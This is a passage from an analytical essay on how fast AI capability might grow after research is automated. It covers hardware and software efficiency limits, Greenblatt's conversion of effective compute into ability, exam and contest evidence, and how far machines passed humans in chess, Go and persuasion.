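With 4-bit numbers, the GB200's efficiency could still improve about 1,000-fold. More room remains at 4 bits than at 16 because switching to 4 bits made the chip only about four times as efficient, whereas the model allows a 16-fold gain. Depending on the number format, present chip technology has room for two or three more orders of magnitude of improvement.

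Energy alone would not stop much larger training runs. Ho and colleagues calculate that CMOS chips at their 16-bit limit could do about 10^35 FLOP with all the energy the world used in 2021, roughly ten billion times the computation used to train GPT-4. Other constraints, such as memory bandwidth, could slow chips down much earlier. Soon after GPT-4's release, Asterisk reported that arithmetic speed had risen 90,000-fold in 20 years but memory bandwidth only 30-fold. In its most pessimistic scenario, training compute could grow no more than threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 would arrive in 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, and a year later it trained Astra with about 50 times as much computation as GPT-4. Because that scenario was so far off, other claims that a bottleneck will soon halt progress should be treated with caution.

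### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only when a computer erases information. Suppose a circuit adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, 8. The inputs could also have been 2 and 6, so the circuit has lost information and must release heat. If it keeps both the 8 and the 3, the other input must have been 5, so no information is lost and Landauer's limit sets no minimum energy for the step.

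A reversible computer would do every step this way. To avoid filling its memory with leftover numbers, it could copy the final answer, then run the calculation backwards, which would roughly double the work. Its circuits would also have to switch slowly to waste little energy, so it would need more of them to work at the same speed. Forethought thinks reversible computing could conceivably go beyond its six OOMs but does not estimate how far. Ho and colleagues expect that training runs larger than 10^35 FLOP would require a radical change such as adiabatic computing, a related approach that recovers much of the energy used in switching. Existing chips can't work this way, so reversible computing wouldn't improve the hardware companies already own.

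### Building more chips

Forethought bases its estimate for chip production on energy supply. Data centres use 1–1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10–20% of that, so AI chips use 0.1–0.3%. Their share could perhaps rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could also supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Together, these would give AI chips 300,000 times as much energy, an increase of a little over five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would supply about a billion times more than that, adding another nine orders of magnitude.

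These figures matter little for the first year or two after human-level AGI. AI computing capacity has grown 3.4-fold a year, partly because chips have improved. At that pace, a gain of five orders of magnitude would take more than nine years.

### How much trust the software ceiling deserves

The software estimate matters most for existing chips, and it has the weakest evidence. A critic of the longer Forethought paper asked why a fundamentally better algorithm should bring a 3- to 30-fold gain rather than a 300-fold or three-million-fold one, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The critic also worried that running a simulation on such guesses would make them look more reliable than they are.

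Davidson agreed that this item was "especially ungrounded", because it covered every improvement not listed elsewhere. He interviewed people about ways to surpass the brain's efficiency, asked them to guess the size of each gain, and had others review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than his range, but he thinks the exercise was still informative, because the interviews might have turned up no large improvements and they turned up several. That is a reasonable argument that the brain's efficiency can be surpassed, but it gives little support to any particular number of orders of magnitude.

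Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, argued for a higher upper end. He noticed that the high guesses multiply to 14 OOMs, not the 12 the paper originally gave, and he didn't think 14 was so extreme for the limits of what any technology could do. He pointed out that the cost of transistors fell by about eight OOMs between 1969 and 2005. Energy efficiency is an even better example. Ho and colleagues note that computers have become about a quadrillion times (15 OOMs) more efficient since the ENIAC of 1946, although this took nearly 80 years.

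Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas his estimate starts from the brain. He calculated that chips could exceed the brain's energy efficiency by only about six OOMs before they reached Landauer's limit. This comparison is of limited use, because a limit on energy efficiency implies little about learning efficiency. He still thought it reasonable to raise the top of his range from 10 to 16 OOMs beyond the brain, though 16 seemed too high to him. Using 16 OOMs in his growth model hardly changed the chance of fitting more than three years of progress into one, but it raised the chance of fitting in more than ten years from about 15% to about 25%.

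Finnveden also weakened one of the paper's arguments for caution. Davidson and Houlden had pointed out that Epoch AI found a 100-fold gain over three years in the efficiency of training a model to GPT-2's level of performance, but no examples of much larger gains. Finnveden objected that this measures catch-up progress, which means reaching an existing level of performance with less compute, and Davidson agreed. There may be little room to reduce the compute needed to train a weak model but much more room to get greater ability from a fixed amount of training compute. Neither Finnveden nor Davidson knew of data on the second kind of gain.

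The supply of training data may be a more serious problem. Language models improved quickly partly because the internet already existed for developers to train them on, and automated researchers are unlikely to find another source so large and easy to use. They would have to create their own data, for example by building practice environments or recording how they solve tasks. Davidson hopes this could work better than internet text, most of which was never meant to teach the skills that AI systems lack. He also called the lack of careful thought about data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model.

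Progress could also stall long before software reaches any ultimate limit. Forethought acknowledges that returns to research might fall sharply before then, perhaps because further gains require huge experiments that a company can't run on its existing chips. Returns might instead stay close to their current level until software is within one OOM of the limit. Erdil and Barnett doubt that rapid AI-driven software progress would last for more than one OOM. If they are right, nobody would get near the limit without buying more hardware, even if existing chips had room for ten OOMs of better software.

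## How much smarter does ten times more effective compute make a system?

Effective compute measures inputs, so knowing how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of progress remain doesn't tell us how much smarter AI would become. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, proposed a way to convert OOMs into gains in intelligence in the nonprofit's June 2025 post *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* He warns that the post is more speculative and confusing than his usual writing.

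He estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute lets a company run 3 times as many copies of its AI, makes each copy 1.25 times as fast, and also makes each copy smarter. He measures the gain in intelligence as either a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, such as from 2,000th best to 100th best, or a rise in ability of about 1.2 standard deviations. The estimate applies to tenfold increases that come from better software after AI research is fully automated.

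A company gets all three gains together because researchers make different kinds of discoveries, some of which make a model cheaper or faster without making it smarter. Greenblatt therefore guesses that a company that cared only about intelligence would get 1.3 or 1.4 SDs per OOM, not much more than 1.2. He doesn't derive the figures for copies and speed from data, and he describes the mix as one he speculates is achievable.

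### Six OOMs, worked through

Greenblatt's example uses six OOMs, his median guess for the first year after full automation. That would be two jumps, each as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, by the rule of thumb that Davidson and colleagues use.

He supposes that the company starts with 20,000 copies, each working at 50 times human speed. He gets the speed by multiplying four guesses: 3 for working around the clock, 5 for faster thinking, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for handing easier steps to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50. He also supposes that each copy is about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher and, after time to adapt, perhaps as good as the hundredth-best person in similar fields.

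| | At full automation | Six OOMs later, calculated exactly | Six OOMs later, as Greenblatt rounds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 20,000 | 14.6 million | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 191 times | 200 times |
| Amount of work, in human researchers | 1 million | 2.8 billion | 4 billion |
| Ability in AI research, compared with the best person | 0.5 SDs below | 6.7 SDs above | about 6 SDs above |
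| Ability in other research, compared with the best person | 1 SD below | 6.2 SDs above | about 6 SDs above |

The number of copies rises by a factor of 3^6, or 729, which Greenblatt rounds to 1,000. Speed rises by a factor of 1.25^6, or 3.8, which he rounds to 4. Together, the roundings make the workforce about 40% too large. That hardly matters, because the starting figures are guesses and the unrounded workforce of 2.8 billion would still be about a third of the world's population.

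### Six SDs above the best person

To explain what 6 SDs would mean, Greenblatt imagines a profession with two million members whose abilities follow a normal curve. The best of them is about 5 SDs above the median. For abilities beyond that, he imagines many copies of the Earth, each with its own two million professionals, and asks how many you would have to search to find somebody that good.

| SDs above the median | Position | Improvement in rank over one SD lower |
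|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000th | |
| 1 | 317,000th | 3-fold |
| 2 | 45,500th | 7-fold |
| 3 | 2,700th | 17-fold |
| 4 | 63rd | 43-fold |
| 5 | best on about 2 Earths | 110-fold |
| 6 | best on about 500 Earths | 290-fold |
| 7 | best on about 400,000 Earths | 770-fold |
| 11 | best on about 3 × 10^21 Earths | 40,000-fold |

The best person is 5 SDs above the median, so a system 6 SDs above the best person would be 11 SDs above the median. The gap between the system and the best person would be one SD larger than the gap between the best person and the median. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably reaches its limit at 7 to 9 SDs above the median, in which case no person could be this able, no matter how large the population. He adds that the system might not be qualitatively far beyond human limits, at least on most tasks.

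Measuring by rank gives a much smaller result. Six OOMs improve the system's rank by a factor of 20^6, or 64 million, which Greenblatt rounds to eight factors of ten. If the system began as the hundredth best in a field, two of those factors bring it to first place, and the other six make it the best among the people of a million Earths. On a normal curve, that is about 2.2 SDs above the best person, compared with 6.2 when the improvement is measured in SDs.

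The two versions differ because, on a normal curve, each further SD above the median cuts the share of people who are better by a larger factor. In the rank version, each OOM divides the share of people who are better than the system by 20, wherever the system starts. In the SD version, each OOM raises the system by 1.2 SDs, and the share falls roughly as e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of SDs above the median. The next OOM therefore cuts the share about 20-fold for a system that starts at 1.5 SDs, as in the rank version, but about 1,000-fold for one that starts at 5 SDs.

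Greenblatt prefers the SD version overall. He thinks the best Go program anyone could now build would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths, and that the rank version makes progress beyond the best humans too slow to allow for this. But he suspects the rank version is more accurate near the level of top experts, because AI systems have historically taken longer to pass through that range than the SD version predicts. The system in his example starts in that range, so the first OOM or two might each add less than 1.2 SDs.

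### Exam results

The figure of 1.2 SDs comes mainly from tests that both people and AI models have taken. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on exams written for people and estimates what percentage of test-takers each model beat. Greenblatt converts these percentiles into SDs. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile, 0.25 SDs below the mean, and GPT-4 scored at the 83rd, 0.95 SDs above it, a gain of 1.2 SDs. He uses GPT-4's results without image input because GPT-3.5 could not read images.

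The table lists the exams he used and five that he left out. The GRE is an exam for applicants to graduate school, and AP exams test secondary school students on university-level material.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gain in SDs | Did Greenblatt use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT | 40 | 83 | 1.2 | yes |
| SAT, average of two parts | 87 and 70 | 93 and 89 | 0.5 | yes |
| GRE Quantitative | 25 | 62 | 1.0 | yes |
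| GRE Verbal | 63 | 96 | 1.4 | yes |
| AP Calculus | 0–7 | 43–59 | about 1.9 | yes |
| GRE Writing | 54 | 54 | 0 | no |
| AP English Language | 14–44 | 14–44 | about 0 | no |
| AP English Literature | 8–22 | 8–22 | about 0 | no |
| Bar exam | about 10 | about 90 | 2.6 | no |
| Biology Olympiad semifinal | 31–33 | 99–100 | 2.8 or more | no |

The five results he used average 1.2 SDs, and adding the other five lowers the average only to about 1.1, so he did not choose exams that favoured his conclusion. But the individual gains range from zero to nearly 3 SDs, and the average depends on which subjects the exams happened to cover. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on the three exams that mainly test writing.

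To get SDs per OOM, we also need the gap in effective compute between the models, which OpenAI did not publish. Greenblatt uses an outside estimate that GPT-3.5 took about a tenth of GPT-4's training compute. He thinks OpenAI also trained GPT-3.5 slightly inefficiently to make it cheaper to run, so he puts the gap at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. Dividing the average gain of 1.2 SDs by that gap gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM.

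The bar exam shows how much a model's percentile depends on the people it is compared with. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traces GPT-4's 90th-percentile figure to score tables for a February sitting, when most candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July. The paper puts GPT-4 at about the 62nd percentile among first-time takers. It puts GPT-4 a little below the middle among those who passed, and at about the 15th percentile of that group on the essays.

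Changing the comparison to first-time candidates lowers GPT-4's position by a full SD. It hardly affects the gain, because GPT-3.5 also falls, from about the 10th percentile to the 2nd, and the gap shrinks only from 2.6 SDs to 2.4. Greenblatt's estimate of the rate of progress depends on gains, so the change barely affects it. But his claim that a system would end up 6 SDs above the best person also depends on where the system starts, so an error of one SD there changes the result by one SD.

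### Programming and mathematics contests

Greenblatt's other evidence from AI models comes from o1-preview, o1 and o3, OpenAI's first reasoning models. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tested them on simulated contests from Codeforces, a website where programmers compete for ratings. The contests took place after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The earliest model, o1-preview, reached the 62nd percentile, o1 the 89th, and an early version of o3 the 99.8th.

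Greenblatt describes each model as about 1 SD better than the last. The published percentiles give steps of 0.9 and 1.65 SDs, which are uneven but fit the SD version better than the rank version. The share of competitors ahead of the newest model fell from 38% to 11% and then to 0.2%, so rank improved 3.5-fold in the first step and 55-fold in the second.

OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1 and ten times as much reasoning when answering. Greenblatt considers a similar tenfold increase in compute from o1-preview to o1 only plausible.

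Even the figure for o3 is ambiguous. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that it almost certainly refers to reasoning training alone, which was then a small part of the total. In DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's, reasoning training used about 20% as much compute as pre-training. If o1 had the same proportions, ten times more reasoning training would have raised its total training compute only 2.5-fold, or 0.4 OOMs. The improvement from o1 to o3 would then be about 4 SDs per OOM instead of 1.65. Greenblatt thinks counting reasoning training alone makes his estimate only slightly too low, because most of the improvement on contest problems comes from that training.

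Comparing o1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without the reasoning training, also suggests a higher figure. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) puts GPT-4o at the 11th percentile on Codeforces and o1 at the 89th, a gain of about 2.5 SDs. If the tenfold compute-equivalent gain that Epoch AI estimated for mathematics and science also holds for programming, one OOM of effective compute added about 2.5 SDs.

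Some of the gains in contests came from using more compute on each answer. OpenAI entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Without further training, that version rose from the 93rd percentile to the 98th on Codeforces, or 0.6 SDs, when a program chose the best of its many attempts. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* reports that o3 earned its Codeforces rating of 2727, almost the same as the one in OpenAI's paper, by taking a vote among an undisclosed number of attempts.

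In Greenblatt's conversion, ten times more effective compute is supposed to bring more copies and higher speed as well as greater intelligence. But a model that has to think ten times as long about each problem leaves fewer chips for other copies, so the contests can't show that a company would get all three gains at once.

The mathematics evidence comes from the AIME, an exam for strong American high school students. With one attempt at each problem, o1-preview solved 45% of the 2024 exam and o1 solved 74%. Greenblatt says the steps from o1-preview to o1 and from o1 to o3 are again about 1 SD each, but he gives no percentiles. The exam soon became too easy to use for further comparison, as o3 solved 98.4% of the 2025 exam with a programming tool.

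### Brain size and IQ

Greenblatt also estimates how much more intelligent a person would be with ten times as much brain. He starts from a correlation of about 0.3 between brain volume and IQ, which means that people whose brains are 1 SD larger than average have IQs about 0.3 SDs higher, on average. One SD of brain volume is about 12%. Adding 12% repeatedly, it takes about 20 steps to reach a brain ten times as large:

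1.12^20 ≈ 10, and 20 × 0.3 = 6 SDs of IQ

This calculation treats tenfold brain volume as equivalent to tenfold training compute. But a developer who makes a model ten times as large would normally also train it on about ten times as much data, which takes 100 times as much compute. With only ten times the compute, the model would be about three times as large, and the gain would be 3 standard deviations.

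Greenblatt also considers the possibility that the number of synapses rises faster than brain volume, so that a brain 12% larger has 19% more synapses. He says this gives 5 SDs per OOM, but his inputs give about 4. His best guess from the brain comparison is 4 to 5 SDs for an OOM of better software. This guess is below 6 partly because a brain ten times as large would also take ten times as much computation to run.

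Researchers disagree about how strong the correlation is. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, combined 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and confirmed that it is positive, but note that earlier reviews reached very different figures. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* cites a correlation of 0.24 from a review of about 8,000 people, 0.31 from a reanalysis limited to healthy adults, and up to 0.39 in studies with better intelligence tests. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* cites another large study that found 0.19, and suggests that older figures may be too high because researchers published strong correlations more often than weak ones. Putting 0.19 and 0.39 into Greenblatt's calculation widens his range of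 3 to 6 SDs per OOM to about 2 to 8.

The extrapolation is a much bigger weakness. Nobody has a brain 20 SDs larger than average, so we have no evidence that each further 12% would keep adding 0.3 SDs of IQ. Greenblatt assumes that each SD multiplies brain volume by 1.12. If each SD instead adds 12% of the average brain's volume, a tenfold increase is 75 SDs, and the same correlation implies a gain of more than 22 SDs of IQ. Human brains vary too little in size for us to tell which assumption is better. The correlation may not be causal either. As Greenblatt points out, ageing both shrinks the brain and lowers IQ, and harmful mutations may do the same.

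A correlation of 0.3 also means brain size accounts for only about 9% of the variation in IQ. Most of the differences between people must come from other factors, such as how their brains are wired or what they have learned. This gives some support to the idea that a better design can add a lot of intelligence without more computation, but we can't use it to estimate how much one OOM of software would add.

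| Evidence | SDs per OOM | Total gain from six OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Five exams, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 5 to 7 SDs |
| Codeforces, if each step was one OOM | 0.9 to 1.65 | 5 to 10 SDs |
| Brain size, as Greenblatt calculates it | 3 to 6 | 18 to 36 SDs |
| Greenblatt's overall figure | 1.2 | 7.2 SDs |

Greenblatt gives most weight to the estimate from AI models, because he expects automated research to continue that trend, at least initially. He raises his figure a little above 1 because of the brain estimate and an estimate of 2 to 4 SDs per OOM from the learning curve of the Go program AlphaGo Zero. He says the precision of 1.2 is misleading and describes his view as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars". Using 1 instead of 1.2 matters little, since it would put the system in his example 5 SDs above the best person in most fields rather than 6. The brain figures would put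 it at least 17 SDs above, too far for a comparison with people to mean anything.

### Can human SDs measure a machine?

People who do well on one test of reasoning tend to do well on others, so a percentile on one exam is informative about a person. This is much less true of AI models. GPT-4 was at the 96th percentile on GRE Verbal, the 54th on GRE Writing and below the 5th on Codeforces. The highest and lowest of these results are more than 3 standard deviations apart, a wider gap than GPT-4's average lead over GPT-3.5.

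Results can differ almost as much within one skill. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rated models separately on different classes of Codeforces contest. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was rated 1838 in educational rounds and 1402 in the top division, where problems require more original ideas. That 436-point gap is slightly larger than the 415-point gain from o1-preview to o1. A model could therefore appear to gain or lose nearly an SD because the testers chose different contests.

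A percentile also depends on who else is competing. The version of o1 that OpenAI entered in the Olympiad reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces but only the 49th in the Olympiad, because its competitors there were some of the best school-age programmers in the world. On paper, that is a difference of 2 SDs. Greenblatt acknowledges a similar inconsistency in his own method, since he estimates SDs partly from student tests such as the SAT and applies them to members of a profession. He doesn't think this changes the answer much compared with the other sources of error.

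Even if the scale works up to the best human, the relationship may change beyond that point. The models compared were all within the human range, and two or three data points aren't enough to tell whether the relationship stays linear for another 6 SDs. We also don't know how much an extra SD of ability would help. In AI research, the best scientists at a company seem to be far more productive than the median one, so Greenblatt sees no sign that greater ability stops helping within the human range. In other fields, being 6 SDs better than the best person might bring little advantage because there is little room for improvement.

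*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* argues that extra ability adds more to achievement at the top, using Albert Einstein as an example. In 1905, while working full-time in a patent office, Einstein explained the random motion of small particles, proposed that light comes in discrete packets, and introduced special relativity. His brain can't have been much larger or had much more training than those of other physicists, so the post concludes that a small improvement near his level can greatly increase achievement.

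Commenters on the post reasonably objected that the first person to understand something gets the credit for discovering it, so someone only slightly ahead of everyone else can get credit for most of the discoveries. Einstein's record may reflect his lead over his rivals more than the absolute value of his extra ability. Another commenter thought his advantage was creativity, not raw intelligence. Einstein's example makes steep returns to extra ability at the top believable, but one physicist's career is not enough to measure them.

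### How the conversion fits later models

We can check the conversion by applying it to the years since GPT-4. At one OOM a year, effective compute rose by about 3.7 OOMs between March 2023 and November 2026, which is 4.4 SDs at 1.2 SDs per OOM. GPT-4 was already 0.95 SDs above the average LSAT candidate, so the leading models of November 2026 should be more than 5 SDs above, better than anyone in a group of two million candidates. Yet when Hong tested six of them on ordinary work at Epoch AI that month, none met the standard for an employee.

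That result doesn't disprove the rate of 1.2 SDs, because nobody knows how far below an ordinary employee GPT-4 started. But it shows that SDs on exams are a poor guide to SDs at a job. Greenblatt's example assumes a system that already matches top researchers at their actual work, so the conversion should be based on evidence of how fast AI improves at work, which the exams and contests don't provide.

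Progress in programming contests has been faster than the conversion predicts. GPT-4 was below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, and o3 reached the 99.8th less than two years later, a rise of at least 4.5 SDs. Assuming effective compute grew by one OOM a year, that is more than 2 SDs per OOM.

A virology test that ranks models against human experts gives a result closer to Greenblatt's. GPT-4 Turbo beat 43% of the experts and o3 beat 94%, a gain of 1.7 SDs. A reader of Greenblatt's post calculated this as 0.9 SDs a year, but dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023. OpenAI released it that November, which raises the rate to about 1.2 SDs a year. Greenblatt assumes that effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, so the two rates are equivalent to 0.75 and about 1 SD per OOM.

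METR's time horizons offer a more recent but much rougher check. One guess in the discussion of Greenblatt's post is that each doubling of the time horizon is worth about 0.7 SDs among software engineers. If the horizon doubles every 4.2 months, as the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026, models gain 2 SDs a year, or about 1.7 SDs per OOM. The 0.7 figure is a wild guess, so this is hardly independent evidence.

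### Extrapolating from the climb to the top

Greenblatt also estimates the gain without using effective compute. Suppose AI takes two years to get from the level of a median employee at an AI company to the level of its best few researchers. If automated research then produces five years' worth of progress at the old rate, AI should advance by another 5/2, or 2.5, such gaps. He puts the median employee 1.5 SDs above the median of a broader field of two million, and the best few researchers 4.5 SDs above it, so each gap is 3 SDs and the total gain is 7.5 SDs.

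This is close to the 7.2 SDs from the other method, but the agreement means little, because he chose the two years as an illustration. If the climb took three years, the same calculation would give 5 SDs.

AI will probably already be speeding up research during the climb from the median employee to full automation, and the method has to correct for that. In another of his examples, the climb takes only one year, 2027, but research runs at three times its normal speed. The climb therefore counts as three years of ordinary progress, and five more years of ordinary progress amount to 1.7 gaps, or 5 SDs. Without the correction, the forecast would be five gaps, or 15 SDs.

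The method's main advantage is that it could use real measurements of the work that matters, such as how much a researcher improves an algorithm with a given amount of computing. Greenblatt thinks it might be the best way to forecast further progress once AI has fully automated the research. Until then, the length of the climb also has to be forecast.

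## How far did machines pass the best humans once they had drawn level?

Greenblatt's conversion extends a trend from within the human range to levels no person has reached. Machines have already passed the best people in a few fields, so we can check how long that took and how much further they went.

### Chess

Chess players measure their strength in Elo points. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 points and an average player at 1500. The human record is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The first complete chess program, from about 1957, seems to have played at around 800, although the evidence is poor. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove it was the stronger player overall. Programs' ratings passed the human record in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and the record was Kasparov's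 2851. Programs therefore took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman.

Machines went from amateur to world-champion strength in less than half that time. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the top program of 1984 a rating of 1631, the level of a fairly good amateur. Machines reached world-champion strength a little over 20 years later.

Chess programs kept improving at a similar pace after they passed the best humans. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose by about 58 points a year from 1984 to 2006 and about 47 a year from 2006 to July 2020, when it was 3558.

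In May 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rated Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 in fast games. Carlsen has 2804 on the world chess federation's December list and is the only player above 2800, according to Sportal.bg's *Каруана отново е номер 2 в света, преднината на Карлсен е нищожна* (2026). The gap is 988 points. If a draw counts as half a point, a player who leads by d points should score on average:

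1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game

A 988-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.997 per game. Carlsen would therefore score about a third of a point in 100 games, equivalent to one draw in every 150.

The two ratings come from separate pools of players, so subtracting one from the other is risky. CCRL calculates its ratings from games between programs. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists Stockfish 18 at 4093 points for one chess variant and 3829 for another. Comparing the top Swedish rating of 2020 with Carlsen's record instead gives a gap of 676 points, at which he would draw about one game in 25.

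We can roughly convert the gap into standard deviations (SDs). In Greenblatt's imagined profession of two million people, the best person is 5 SDs above the median. If the 1,382 points between an average chess player and Carlsen's record also equal 5 SDs, then Stockfish is about 3.3 SDs above the record, 20 years after programs passed it. In Greenblatt's example, AI gets about 6 SDs above the best researchers within a year. His forecast therefore depends on automated research being far faster than the human research that improved chess programs. The slower progress in chess doesn't refute him, because chess programs don't do research on chess programming.

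### Go

In Go, machines pulled ahead much more suddenly. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates the first program to 1968 and estimates that programs were better than human beginners by 1987. They took another 30 years to reach the top, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. That October, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. At their pace after 2006, chess programs would have needed nearly eight years to gain that much.

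We can only guess how much stronger Go programs could be today. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt thinks the best one that 10^25 FLOP could now produce might be 3 to 8 orders of magnitude of effective compute beyond the point at which programs first beat the best human.

He also used AlphaGo Zero to estimate how much ability an OOM of compute adds, reading the figures by eye from a graph of one training run. Between hours 15 and 40, the program rose from about 2400 points, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, to about 4000, somewhat better than the best. He counts this as about 1.9 SDs, assuming a field of 100,000 to a million players. The compute used had grown by a factor of 40/15, or 0.43 OOMs, so the gain was a little over 4 SDs per OOM.

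Greenblatt lowers this to a range of 2 to 4 and gives it limited weight, for several reasons:

- Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. Late in training, developers make smaller adjustments to the model's parameters, which can raise performance quickly.
- The model in this run was probably not the best size for the compute. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.
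- He suspects that the original AlphaGo, which first learned by imitating human games, moved through the human range much more slowly.
- AlphaGo Zero searches through possible moves before it plays. Without the search, he thinks the gain might be closer to 1 SD per OOM.

One program passed the world's thousand best Go players in about a day, whereas Go programs had taken more than 30 years to get from beginner to champion. Researchers spent most of those years finding a method that worked and waiting for fast enough computers. If the first human-level AI already uses a method that keeps improving with more training, it could pass the best humans quickly. If it needs another discovery on the scale of AlphaGo's, the slower history of Go programs is the better guide to its pace.

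### Other tasks

AI Impacts collected similar histories for other tasks. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts with a program that appeared on television in 1956 and ends in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games against the world champion before he withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020), about a computer war game, ends in 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0.

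Two of the tasks involve images. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) is about sorting photographs into categories, and AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* is about diagnosing an eye disease.

| Task | Range crossed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner to above the best human | about 49 |
| English draughts | beginner to world champion | about 38 |
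| Go | beginner to above the best human | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | beginner to strong professional | about 21 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | just below expert to expert | about 10 |
| Sorting photographs | untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The shortest time in the table, for photographs, partly reflects how AI Impacts defined the human range. The bottom of the range was the median score of five volunteers, 81%, and the top was one trained person's score, about 95%. Nobody spends a lifetime practising this task as chess masters practise chess, so an exceptional person might have done much better.

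Tests of diagnosis have a different problem, because researchers usually compare a system's answers with the pooled opinion of several experts. A system that noticed a sign of disease they had all missed would lose marks. Such a test can show that a machine has drawn level with individual experts, but it can't measure how far the machine has passed the panel.

Language models have since crossed the range of human skill in one difficult field, competitive programming, much faster than most of these programs crossed theirs. On Codeforces, OpenAI's models went from below the 5th percentile to the 99.8th in less than two years, though a few competitors were still ahead. The models had already learned a great deal about programming from text, while the early chess programmers had to start from almost nothing. A human-level AI would start with even more knowledge, which is a reason to expect AI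 to cross such ranges faster in future.

### Persuading people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human experts who had strong reasons to do well. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in opinion relative to the shift after a chat about something unrelated.

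| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | none | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | about 8 more hours, with the AI as a practice partner | 9.7 |
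| AI | instructions to provide information | about 13 to 14 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best persuaders could win £1,000. Even so, the best person scored an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI. The AI's lead over the best person was about three-quarters as large as the best person's lead over a random member of the public. That ratio is rough because the statistical method pulls individual estimates towards the average of their group.

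The AI's lead seems to have come from writing faster and at greater length. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the shift in opinion. Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones.

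StarCraft raises the same issue, since AlphaStar compares less well with people if it can't give commands faster than they can. Limiting its speed makes the comparison of skill fairer, but an AI at work would have no such limit. Judged by who gets more done, the unlimited AI is the better persuader, but the experiment gives little reason to think that it understands people better than a champion debater does.

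In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by 21 pence. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the first three experiments, a typical follow-up after ten months found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had disappeared. The study covered only text conversations between strangers, so a trusted friend or a salesperson talking in person might do better.

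### When being smarter stops helping

Some tasks leave little room for greater intelligence to help. In 2007, researchers worked out how either side in English draughts can force a draw from the start of the game. A superintelligence could do no better than draw against an opponent who played that way, although it might find more ways to beat people who make mistakes. *Intermediate Superintelligence* describes something similar in chess, where computers that analyse the opening for a very long time mostly choose moves that people have used for decades. The essay speculates that in complex work, too, the number of possibilities may grow so fast that people are already near the practical limit. It also claims that no computer could beat the world champion after giving up its queen, but it cites no match as evidence.

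Chaotic systems such as the weather set another kind of limit, because small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about ten doublings, or 20 days. Greater intelligence could improve the forecasting model and suggest where to put more instruments, but it couldn't work out the state of air that nobody had measured.

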